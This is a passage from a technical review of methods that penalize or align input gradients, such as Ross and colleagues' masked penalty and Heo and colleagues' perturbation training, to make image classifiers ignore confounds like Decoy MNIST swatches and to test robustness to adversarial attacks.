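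Ross and colleagues used a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. On ordinary MNIST, it classified 98% of training images and 96% of test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST, its training accuracy was 99.6%, but its test accuracy was only 55%. In one example, both the gradient and LIME showed that the network had misclassified a 7 as a 3 because of its swatch. The network still made some use of the digits, since guessing would have given a test accuracy of about 10%. Ross and colleagues suggest it did so because the swatch rule is not especially simple and the digits are not especially hard.

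They then trained the network with a mask that marked the 16 swatch pixels in each image. Test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same as on ordinary MNIST.

Other groups have repeated the experiment with different networks. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found that the masked penalty raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, reported an increase from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same accuracy their convolutional network reached without swatches. They also added swatches to Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. There the penalty raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% without swatches. The confound harmed some networks much more than others, but the penalty removed nearly all of the harm in all these tests.

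These results measure robustness to a confound, not to adversarial attacks. Ross and colleagues ran no attacks and mentioned adversarial examples only as a possible future use. The random swatches were not designed to fool any particular network, and the penalty does not constrain the gradient on the other 768 pixels, which an attacker could change. A confound can also change pixels by more than an attack budget allows. Going from the shade for a 7 to the shade for a 3 changes each swatch pixel by 100 brightness levels, while a budget of 0.3 on MNIST allows about 77. The 96% accuracy on Decoy MNIST therefore cannot be compared with the robust accuracies that Ross and Doshi-Velez measured a year later with the uniform penalty.

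### Iris-Cancer and the toy colour task

Iris-Cancer is a small tabular dataset with a similar trap. Ross and colleagues took 100 cases from a breast cancer dataset, 50 from each class, and added four measurements of an iris flower to each case. They used a different iris species for each class, so the flower measurements predict the diagnosis. The resulting dataset has 34 features.

The network's test accuracy averaged 92% over 350 random splits into training and test data. It fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. With a mask on those four features, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. The 11-point drop amounts to only about four of the roughly 33 cases in each test set, but averaging over 350 splits makes it unlikely to be chance. The gradients highlighted the flower measurements, but LIME missed them and identified a single important feature,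 which came from the cancer data.

In the toy colour task, a network can classify the images perfectly with either of two rules. The images have 5 by 5 pixels in four possible colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all match and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. When Ross and colleagues trained the network without the penalty, it learned the corner rule every time. When they penalized the gradient on the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. Over a wide range of intermediate penalty strengths and numbers of annotations, it used a mixture of the two.

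The switch required annotations on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated images. This is probably because otherwise, with 50 annotated images among roughly 20,000, about half of the batches of 256 would contain none and so would not penalize the corner rule.

Annotations can also reduce the amount of training data needed. With a mask on everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But a mask on the corners alone lowered accuracy with few examples, because it pushed the network towards the top-row rule. That rule may be harder to learn because four corners can match in only 4 ways, while three top-row pixels can all differ in 24 ways.

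Later tests on digits suggest that a few annotations can be enough. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks sufficed on Decoy MNIST, and that masks covering only part of the swatch worked nearly as well as complete ones (gains of 19.6 and 19.9 points). On the clothing pictures, partial masks were less effective, gaining 24.2 points compared with 31.1 for complete masks. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) used a version of Decoy MNIST with swatches in all four corners. Feedback on 189 of the 54,000 training images raised accuracy from 72.5% to about 97%, compared with 98.7% without swatches.

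### Setting λ when the validation data share the confound

Researchers usually choose the λ that gives the highest validation accuracy. This fails if the validation images have the same confound as the training images. On Decoy MNIST, a network that uses the swatches would score close to 99.6% on such images, while one that ignores them would score about 96%, so this method would select no penalty at all.

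Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the "right reasons" term is about as large as the cross-entropy at the start of training. In most of their experiments, this gave a λ₁ of 1,000. The two terms need to match only roughly, because being off by a factor of ten made little difference to test accuracy. If λ₁ is far too large, the cross-entropy has little effect and the network does no better than guessing. This happens because a network that gives every class the same probability for every input has a gradient of zero everywhere, so its penalty is zero.

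This rule needs no clean data, but it is a rule of thumb that Ross and colleagues checked against test accuracy on problems where they knew the confound. Rieger and colleagues instead chose λ on a validation set. This can work only if the validation images break the link between the confound and the label, and anyone who has such images can also use them to test for the confound directly.

### Finding another explanation without annotations

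Sometimes nobody knows which features are misleading. For these cases, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure that they call "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a network with an empty mask.
2. For each training example, mark the features whose gradient is at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the features with the largest gradients in the new network to the mask, and repeat.

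The cutoff of 0.67 typically marked 2–5% of the features. Each network must rely on different features from the networks before it. The procedure ends when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the network whose explanations make the most sense.

On the toy colour task, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected when no third rule exists. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the accuracy of ordinary MNIST. On Iris-Cancer, the later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy than the first, because they relied less on the flower measurements.

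The procedure was less stable elsewhere. When λ₁ was high enough to make the penalty a few orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy, the Decoy MNIST results became erratic, and by the last repetition some networks were using the swatches again. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high while test accuracy fluctuated.

Ross also notes in his thesis that the growing mask can end up marking every feature. From then on, the procedure only trains networks with a uniform penalty, and nothing in that penalty makes them differ from one another. This can happen at the first step. Suppose one class lies where two features are both positive and the other where both are negative. Either feature alone would separate the classes, but a network tends to learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both features then have large gradients everywhere,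 so the procedure masks both at once.

His solution is to train several networks at the same time and penalize the similarity of their gradients. For two networks with gradients v and w, the penalty is

(v · w)² / ((v · v)(w · w) + 0.000001),

which is close to 1 if the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example, this produced one network for each feature. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 1 for two networks to 45 for ten, and someone has to choose the number of networks in advance.

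The procedure reduces the need for annotations but still requires human judgement. If the validation data share the confound, they give no evidence that the second Decoy MNIST network is better than the first. A person still has to know that a grey square in the corner should not matter, but makes that judgement once per network instead of once per image.

### From the explanation to the model

The approach depends on the premise that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, forcing the explanation to agree with what people know should make the behaviour agree too. Ross and colleagues name two limits of input gradients that bear on this premise.

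One limitation is that gradients can vanish far from the decision boundary. Summing the log-probabilities fixes this when the cause is the network's confidence, but not when the cause is ReLUs. If x in the earlier term 10 · ReLU(x − 0.9) is the brightness of the swatch, the penalty at x = 0.8 is zero, yet a white swatch (x = 1) would change the output by 1. Decoy MNIST tests this kind of change. In training, every 7 has a swatch of shade 80, so the penalty acts only on the slope at that shade, but the test images pair 7s with other shades. The network still ignored the swatches in the experiments, but the penalty alone doesn't guarantee this.

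Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) based a new method on this in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. They penalize the largest gradient of the masked features anywhere within a set distance of the training image. If that gradient is at most δ, changing the masked features by a distance r within that region changes the output by at most δr.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations. On Decoy MNIST, the unpenalized network averaged 63.9% accuracy over groups of test images and scored 22.4% on the worst group. The original penalty raised these scores to 92.2% and 85.4%. Searching for the maximum with random samples or with an attack similar to PGD raised the average only slightly further, to 93.3% and 93.5% respectively. The third approximation calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the maximum by tracking the lowest and highest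 possible value of every quantity in the network. It averaged 97.0% and scored 94.7% on the worst group.

The original penalty did worse here than in the earlier studies. Ghitu and colleagues argue that it depends on strong weight decay, which also makes it harder for the model to learn from the relevant features. They found that its performance dropped quickly as they used fewer masks, whereas Friedrich and colleagues needed only a few dozen. The two experiments used different training settings, and Ghitu and colleagues reduced the weight decay along with the masks. These differences may explain much of the disagreement.

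The other limit is that single pixels mean little to people, so it is hard to say which ones are irrelevant. Decoy MNIST avoids this problem because the experimenters added the swatches themselves. Rieger and colleagues built a harder case by giving each digit its own colour in training and inverting the colours at test. Colour and shape then occupy the same pixels, so no mask can mark the colour without also marking the shape. The gradient penalty left test accuracy at 0.2%, the same as with no penalty. A method that penalized the contribution of isolated pixels, which carry colour but no shape, reached 31.0%. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) uses the name Decoy-MNIST for a different, harder dataset in which the digit and a coloured decoy randomly swap places, so its scores are not comparable with those above.

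Even when the mask is right, the penalty can change a network's input gradients more than it changes other explanations. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly different explanation maps highlighted the swatch on Decoy MNIST. The penalty reduced the score from 23.1% to 0.0% for input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME and from 38.7% to 13.3% for GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's later layers. The test accuracy suggests that the network had stopped depending on the swatch, so the other maps may be wrong. Without clean test images, it would be hard to tell whether the network still depended on the swatch.

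The most direct test of the premise so far is more discouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three confounds: a coloured square in a corner, a background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. The confound agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They tested two methods: one penalizes gradients outside the clothing, similar to the penalty Ross and colleagues used, and the other trains the gradient map to match the outline of the clothing.

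Both methods made the explanations look better, raising the share of the gradient map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average. But when the confound was random at test, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on average, even though Dembinsky and colleagues had chosen the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on those same test images. When they tested the networks on the clothing alone and the confound alone, the gradient methods had only a weak and inconsistent effect on which one the networks relied on.

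Training on copies of the images that showed only the clothing worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. This method uses the same masks but changes the data instead of the explanation. It was most effective against corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, which a mask can remove cleanly, and least effective against the colour cast.

Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that agreement with human annotations stops being good evidence about a model once training directly optimizes that agreement. This does not overturn the Decoy MNIST result, where the penalty recovered over 40 points of accuracy. They used a much deeper network, with 18 layers, and masks that covered the entire background instead of 16 pixels. In a deeper network, the gradient at a training image may be a weaker guide to what happens when the confound changes by a large amount, although they did not test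 this explanation.

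## Masked penalties against perturbation training on confounded images

The masked gradient penalty controls a network's slope only at the training images. Juyeon Heo, Vihari Piratla, Matthew Wicker and Adrian Weller argued in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) that this is a serious weakness when the confound is larger or more varied than the swatch in Decoy MNIST. They instead treat the mask as a robustness requirement, meaning that the network's answer should stay the same whatever appears in an irrelevant region, and train the network on images with the marked regions altered.

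### Perturbing only the marked region

Their training loss is

L(x) + α · max over ε of L(x + ε ⊙ m), with every entry of ε between −κ and κ,

where L is the cross-entropy and m is the same kind of mask that the gradient penalty uses. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the perturbation reaches only the marked features. The number κ limits its size, and α sets the weight of the second term. This is adversarial training with the attacker confined to the mask. The changes need not be hard to see, so κ can be much larger than an ordinary perturbation budget.

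Heo and colleagues tried three ways to approximate the maximum. The simplest averages the loss over random noise in the marked region. The second uses seven steps of PGD to search for the worst perturbation. The third, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of every quantity in the network, as the best-scoring method of Ghitu and colleagues later did. It then trains on the worst combination of scores, the lowest for the correct class and the highest for the others. This covers every allowed perturbation but works poorly in large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend it only for networks with fewer than about four layers.

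### The gap between training points

A network can satisfy the gradient penalty and still use the confound. Suppose x₂ is the confound, the training examples lie at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the network's output contains the term 3x₂² − 2x₂³. The slope of this term, 6x₂ − 6x₂², is zero at both training values, so the masked penalty is zero too. Yet the output rises by 1 between them, with a slope of 1.5 at the halfway point.

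Smoothing the network closes this gap. If the slope along x₂ can change at a rate of at most C, the output can differ by at most C/4 between the two points. The term above has a C of 6, and guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 would require a C below 0.4. Weight decay, the usual way to smooth a network, cannot target x₂ alone, so it also limits how sharply the network can respond to the features that matter. Perturbation training with κ = 1 needs no such smoothing here, because the attacker can move an example from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 1 and expose the difference.

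Heo and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a three-layer network on points in a plane. The vertical coordinate was the confound, so the correct boundary between the classes was a vertical line. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was vertical at all the training points but curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened it. Interval bound propagation gave a nearly vertical boundary without weight decay.

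They also prove a version of the argument for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions with an adjustable length scale. A long length scale means that the function changes slowly. Even if the slope along the confound is zero at every training point, moving the confound by δ changes the output by at least an amount proportional to δ · α/β. In this result, α/β is the average of one over the squared length scale, so only a very smooth function makes the change small. For perturbation training, the change is at most

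2g · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max,

where δ_max is the largest distance along the confound from any input to a training point, and f_max is the largest output. The remaining factor, g, is the largest distance along the confound from any input to one that the network already handles well. If training covers the whole range, g is zero and the function can be as rough as the data require.

The first of these proofs uses an approximation that holds only when δ is much smaller than the distance to every training point. Confounds often change by large amounts, so the proof supports the argument without settling it. A separate result for two-layer ReLU networks is closer to practice. In these networks, the possible change grows with the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalizes.

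Perturbation training also has a weakness when the marked region is large. Suppose that D irrelevant features all equal the label exactly, and that one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. If a linear model trains with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10 and a single irrelevant feature, that weight is 0.91. With 392 irrelevant features, half the pixels of an MNIST digit, it is 0.025, and the irrelevant features together get the remaining 0.975. The noise averages out over 392 pixels, so the model can still predict the label from them. PGD avoids this failure because it can push all the pixels in the same direction, but its search becomes less reliable as the region grows.

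### Accuracy on digits, leaves and skin lesions

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of images with known confounds:

- In their version of Decoy-MNIST, half of each training image is a coloured decoy that reveals the label. In the test images, the decoy matches a random other label.
- The plant images show leaves that are either healthy or infected with Cercospora leaf spot. Ordinary networks had learned to use the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the masks mark the background. The test images replace it with the average pixel value.
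- The skin images come from the ISIC collection, with 2,282 cancerous lesions and 19,372 non-cancerous ones. About half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch next to the lesion, and none of the cancerous ones do. The masks mark the patch.

Each cell of the table gives the accuracy averaged over groups of test images, then the accuracy on the worst group, both in %. For the digits and leaves, the groups are the classes. For the skin images, they are cancerous lesions, non-cancerous lesions with a patch, and non-cancerous lesions without one.

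| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| PGD | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty and PGD | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
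| Gradient penalty and interval bounds | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

The combination helped most on Decoy-MNIST, where neither kind of method did well alone. The network's gradients help explain why. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had made the network insensitive to the digit as well. With interval bounds, the gradient on the decoy was 6.7 but only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit, so the network relied mostly on the digit without ignoring the decoy completely.

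Two problems make the Decoy-MNIST figures less certain. The main results list 72.5% and 46.2% for the gradient penalty, but a later table of settings lists its best result as 64.1% and 28.1%. The main results list this second pair of figures for a different method, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error. Also, Heo and colleagues chose the training settings on validation images with randomized decoys, which someone with an unknown confound would not have. Neither problem casts doubt on the combined methods' lead, which is more than 20 points.

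On the leaves, the gradient penalty raised the worst-group accuracy by 13 points, and PGD raised it by 24. The test images have a uniform background, which carries no misleading signal, so they favour any method that makes the network ignore the background. Random noise in the background is a harder test. At the strongest noise level, the average accuracy was 55.8% with ordinary training, 56.1% with the gradient penalty and 67.5% with the penalty and PGD together, where guessing would score 50%. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, describes another background confound, in which networks trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds often rely on whether the picture shows water or land.

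The skin results are the least clear. The gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points over ordinary training, but accuracy varied by 7.4 points between the three runs. The penalty combined with PGD gained 11.6 points and varied by only 1.1.

### The accuracy each method gives up

On the skin images, average accuracy improved but accuracy on cancerous images fell. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. PGD lowered the latter to 71.7%, and the two combined lowered it to 70.4%. Part of this drop may come from removing the shortcut. If a patch always means "not cancer", a missing patch is weak evidence of cancer, and a network that uses it will catch more cancers for the wrong reason. Even so, a doctor would probably care more about the missed cancers than about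 the improved average.

Perturbation training did not fully remove the dependence on the patch either. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches with an average colour, the PGD-trained network's accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2%. The accuracy of the network trained with interval bounds fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. These figures varied by about 17 points between runs.

A fourth test used six classes from Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs with masks for the object and for misleading parts of the scene. The network was an 18-layer ResNet already trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images was 96.4% with ordinary training, 88.3% with the gradient penalty, 93.8% with PGD and 94.6% with both. When random noise was added to the misleading regions, accuracy was 87.5% with ordinary training, 82.2% with the gradient penalty, 90.2% with PGD and 93.8% with both.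 The gradient penalty reduced the drop caused by noise, but its accuracy on unaltered images was so much lower that it still scored below ordinary training. The subset contained only about 600 images, so a difference of a few points corresponds to a handful of photographs.

The better results take more computation. On the skin images, training took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty as without it, 3.5 times with interval bounds and the penalty, 4.9 times with PGD, and 7.0 times with PGD and the penalty. The shorter training time makes interval bounds with the penalty the better choice for small networks. Wicker and Piratla later contributed to a 2025 method by Ghitu and colleagues that merges the two approaches.

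### Penalties on other kinds of explanation

Rieger and colleagues kept the masks but replaced the input gradient with another explanation method, contextual decomposition, which divides each layer's output into the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and that of everything else. At the last layer, this gives the group's share of each class score, and the penalty pushes that share towards zero for an irrelevant group. Unlike an input-gradient penalty, this penalty can therefore treat a coloured patch as one object, including the interactions between its pixels.

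Rieger and colleagues tested their method on the ISIC skin images, using a deep convolutional network (VGG) pretrained on ImageNet. It achieved a better F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, than the gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues could not reproduce this with a smaller network trained from scratch. In their test, the method's average accuracy was 73.4%, against 76.4% for the gradient penalty, and worst-group accuracy was almost equal (60.9% and 60.2%). They attribute the difference between the two studies to the network and the measure. The comparison is therefore unresolved, but the method's advantage is not general.

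The plant images come from a collaboration between computer scientists and plant-disease researchers. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, put an expert into the training loop. The network presents a prediction with an explanation, the expert marks the parts that make no biological sense, and training continues with these corrections. One of their penalties applies to the GradCAM map, which takes less computation to penalize than the input gradient.

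Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, argued that the input gradient leaves out the learning process because it treats the trained network as fixed. They used influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if a training example changed. The full calculation needs the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives with one row for every weight, so they dropped that matrix and kept only the mixed derivative of the loss with respect to the inputs and the weights. The penalty multiplies this derivative by the input gradient and the mask, then squares the result. On Decoy MNIST, it corrected the network in fewer passes through the data than the gradient penalty, but the whole training run took nine minutes instead of seven.

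### How the gradient penalty ranks

Friedrich and colleagues compared all these penalties under the same conditions. They also tested two methods that don't penalize wrong explanations, one that rewards the network when its GradCAM map matches the relevant region and one that trains on extra copies of the images with the confound replaced by random pixels. The table gives test accuracy and, for Decoy MNIST, the effect of useless masks on accuracy (in points) and the training time.

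| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions | Useless masks | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | | 96 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | +3.3 | 492 |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | −4.2 | 291 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | −22.1 | 1,009 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | +17.8 | 451 |
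| Reward for relevant regions | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | +4.1 | 286 |
| Edited copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | +0.3 | 178 |

The gradient penalty was the best method on the clothing and within 0.3 points of the best on the digits, and it was the least sensitive to the choice of λ. Friedrich and colleagues picked each λ by its accuracy on the test images, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The influence-function penalty was slightly better on the digits, but it took twice as long as the gradient penalty and often became unstable. Training on edited copies came close to the gradient penalty with much less computation.

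None of the methods improved accuracy on the skin-image test set, which excluded pictures with patches. The gradient penalty halved the share of the patch that the input-gradient map highlighted, from 33.2% to 16.6%, and Friedrich and colleagues count this as a success because the explanations improved. Dembinsky and colleagues later found that such maps can improve while the network still relies on the confound, which suggests a less favourable reading. Friedrich and colleagues' second test supports that reading. The penalized network scored 94.2% on a test set that included patches and 88.1% on the one without, a wider gap than the ordinary network's (93.0% and 88.4%). Some of this gap may arise because lesions photographed with patches are easier to classify, as Heo and colleagues also suspected.

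They also tried the penalties on networks that had already learned the confound in 50 passes through the data. Accuracy dropped suddenly under the gradient penalty, then recovered fully. Networks given the penalties based on contextual decomposition and influence functions did not recover. Correcting a trained network matters in practice because few people can afford to train a large one from scratch.

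### Annotation cost and faulty masks

Making a mask for every image takes a great deal of work, which Heo and colleagues name as the main limitation of their approach. It takes less work when the confound looks similar in every image. For example, software can find the coloured patches in the skin images. Salient ImageNet extended masking to 52,521 images in 232 classes. People looked at maps of the units that respond to each image and judged what those units had detected, so they didn't have to outline regions by hand.

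People also sometimes mark the wrong regions, and the methods respond differently to these mistakes. Friedrich and colleagues tested useless masks, which marked a small rectangle containing neither the digit nor the swatch. A sound method should ignore such masks. The gradient penalty nearly did, changing accuracy by less than the variation between runs, but the influence-function penalty sometimes reduced accuracy to chance. The contextual decomposition penalty improved accuracy by 17.8 points, almost as much as with correct masks (18.2), so most of its benefit on this dataset came from something other than the annotations.

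The same test does not cover the more harmful mistake of marking part of the object as irrelevant. With such a mask, a perturbation method would train the network to ignore useful evidence, and a gradient penalty would discourage the network from using it.

Masks that miss part of the confound are a bigger problem for methods that change the image than for gradient penalties. On the digits, masks that covered half of the swatch barely weakened the gradient penalty, but they cut the gain from edited copies from 20.0 points to 6.7, because the uncovered half still revealed the label. The perturbation training of Heo and colleagues also leaves unmarked pixels unchanged, so it probably has the same weakness. They left incomplete masks to future work.

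A mask that covers one confound perfectly can still miss another. After the gradient penalty reduced the influence of the coloured patches, the maps for some skin images highlighted dark corners, which Friedrich and colleagues had not known about. Such maps help a person find the next confound, but annotation may take several rounds.

Whether masks are practical for large models is still uncertain. *Using Explanations to Guide Models* notes that earlier tests mostly used simple or synthetic images. It compared several methods on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC and MS COCO and found that guidance can sometimes improve performance. However, the only transformer Heo and colleagues tested had three layers. A penalty on its attention maps, which show how strongly each image patch draws on the others, reached 19.0% on Decoy-MNIST, against 64.6% for PGD on the marked region. The 2026 results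 of Dembinsky and colleagues are not very encouraging either.

### Tests against adversarial attacks

Heo and colleagues borrowed PGD from adversarial training but did not test resistance to adversarial attacks, because they were interested in misleading features of the scene. Friedrich and colleagues measured robustness to faulty annotations.

Shao and colleagues ran an attack, but on networks trained with every pixel marked, so the experiment used no human annotation. The networks had six hidden layers and were trained on MNIST and the toy colour task. As the perturbation grew, the influence-function network's accuracy fell only slightly, while the gradient-penalized and undefended networks lost accuracy quickly.

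Shao and colleagues used an unusual version of FGSM that follows the influence function instead of the loss gradient, which usually makes the attack weaker. Training had also penalized the quantity that the attack relied on, so the attack could fail even if the network wasn't robust, as happens with gradient masking. They report no PGD, transferred or gradient-free attack that could rule this out. The gradient penalty's poor score is also doubtful, since the uniform penalty held up much better on MNIST in tests by Roth and colleagues.

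## Training gradients to match a target image

Adversarially trained networks often have input gradients in which people can recognize the object, although they are not trained for this. Several groups have tested the reverse by training networks to have recognizable gradients and then attacking them. Their method, gradient alignment, assigns a target picture to each training image and adds a loss term that pushes the input gradient towards that picture. If alignment alone makes a network robust, recognizable gradients could be a cause of robustness and not just a by-product.

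The alignment term usually uses the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the target. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two-pixel score 3x₁ − 4x₂ and the target (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves it at 0.6, so the term controls the gradient's direction but not its size. The main choice is the target. DeepDefense uses the input image itself, while other methods use another network's saliency maps, pictures of each class or the edges in the image.

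### Saliency maps from an adversarially trained network

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, combined alignment with a size penalty. Their loss is

cross-entropy − λ_d · cos(g, t) + λ_m · ‖g‖₂,

where g is the gradient of the correct class's score before the softmax and t is the target map. They reasoned that a network needs some sensitivity to its input in order to classify anything, so a penalty that only shrinks the gradient eventually removes useful sensitivity too. They conjectured that a network would do better if it spent its limited sensitivity on features that people also use.

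The researchers took the target maps from a separate network that they had adversarially trained against Euclidean attacks. For most experiments they cleaned up these maps with SmoothGrad, averaging the gradients over 50 copies of each image with random noise added. They then set every value within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero, which left only the strongest features.

The table shows accuracy on clean images and under 40-step PGD with a per-pixel budget of 0.2 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The "size penalty only" network was trained with a penalty on the gradients of all ten class scores and no target image. The maps came from the adversarially trained network.

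| Training | MNIST: clean | MNIST: attacked | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.5% | 9.3% | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Size penalty only | 98.1% | 60.6% | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Aligned with scrambled robust maps | 97.3% | 54.4% | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Aligned with a normal network's maps | 98.0% | 56.0% | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Aligned with robust maps, no SmoothGrad | 98.1% | 64.0% | 85.4% | 39.9% |
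| Aligned with robust maps | 98.2% | 66.9% | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training | 99.4% | 73.0% | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Alignment with robust maps beat the size penalty in every test, but the adversarially trained network was more robust on both datasets and more accurate on clean images. Noack and colleagues note that the aligned network overtook adversarial training under the largest MNIST perturbations. At a perturbation size of 0.30, however, the aligned network scored 11.5% and the adversarially trained one 10.9%, when guessing would give about 10%. At 0.25, the aligned network scored 41.2% and the network that supplied its maps scored 32.1%, but a network adversarially trained with a larger perturbation budget scored 50.0%.

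### Separating direction from size

The scrambled maps have the same pixel values as the real ones but in random positions, so they show nothing recognizable. The network trained on them still had a size penalty. On MNIST, this network kept 45 of the 58 points of robust accuracy that the real maps had added to normal training, and on CIFAR-10 it kept 28 of 46. Most of the protection at these budgets therefore didn't depend on what the map showed. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, the network with real maps classified 14.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 1.9% for the one with scrambled maps and 2.5% for the one with only a size penalty.

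Noack and colleagues also scrambled the MNIST maps in steps, from 10% of the pixels to all of them, keeping the λ values fixed. As the share of scrambled pixels rose, the gradients matched their targets less well and robust accuracy fell. The gradients also became shorter, which would have raised robustness if length were all that mattered. Similarly, the size penalty alone gave shorter gradients than alignment did on both datasets, but less robustness.

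This is the best available evidence that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size, but it has limitations. A scrambled map is not a neutral control because it pushes the gradient in a useless direction, and clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.4% as the scrambling increased. Gradient size is also an incomplete measure, since robustness depends on the gap between the scores divided by the size of that gap's gradient. Noack and colleagues do not report the score gaps, and they measured gradient size on training images, where it can be smaller than on other images. None of the networks in their comparison used the alignment term without the size penalty.

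### Legibility or distillation

A network trained to match the gradient maps of a robust network may become robust through distillation, regardless of how the maps look to people. The scrambling experiment cannot rule this out, because scrambling destroys both the visible picture and the information about the robust network.

The maps from a normally trained network are more informative. On CIFAR-10, applying SmoothGrad to them raised accuracy under attack from 16.7% to 28.0%, still slightly below the result for scrambled robust maps. Cleaner maps were not enough unless they came from a robust network, as we would expect if the distillation objection is right.

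Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps worked better than raw gradients from the same robust network, and that the aligned network sometimes did better than its source. They attribute both results to the maps being closer to human intuition. But a SmoothGrad map averages the gradient at 50 points around the image, so it also contains more information about how the robust network behaves near that image, where attacks take place. They present the method as an experiment, not a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network.

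### Class images and diffusion models as targets

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided robust networks altogether. They argue that methods that copy the gradients of a robust model can't show whether aligned gradients produce robustness, because they rely on earlier adversarial training. Their loss is

cross-entropy + λ · Σₖ [1 − cos(∇ₓzₖ, tₖ)],

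where zₖ is the score of class k and tₖ is the target for that class. Each training image therefore needs a target for every class, not just the correct one. The loss has no size penalty, and the network never trains on perturbed images.

Three of the four kinds of target follow the idea that the gradient for a class should point from the current image x towards a picture of that class. The target is rₖ − x, where rₖ is a single arbitrary training image of class k, the average of all training images of class k, or the training image of class k most similar to x.

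The fourth kind comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise from them in many small steps. At each step the model estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and it can do this with or without being given a class. By Bayes' rule, the two estimates together give the direction in which the class becomes more probable:

∇ₓ log p(k | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | k) − ∇ₓ log p(x).

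This is the input gradient of an ideal classifier. The diffusion model's estimates apply to noisy images, and Ganz and colleagues assume they also hold for the clean image. They chose a medium noise level because the two estimates are almost the same when there is little noise, and are barely related to the image when there is a lot.

Aligning gradients with class-average targets could produce robustness without any knowledge from a robust model. A network would match these targets perfectly if its score for class k were −½‖x − rₖ‖², whose gradient is rₖ − x. Such a network picks the class whose average image is closest to x. The gap between any two of its scores is linear in x, so it has no curvature, and its gradient is the difference between two smooth average images. This classifier would be hard to fool but too crude for photographs. Training balances matching the targets against the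 cross-entropy, which may be why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 81.4%.

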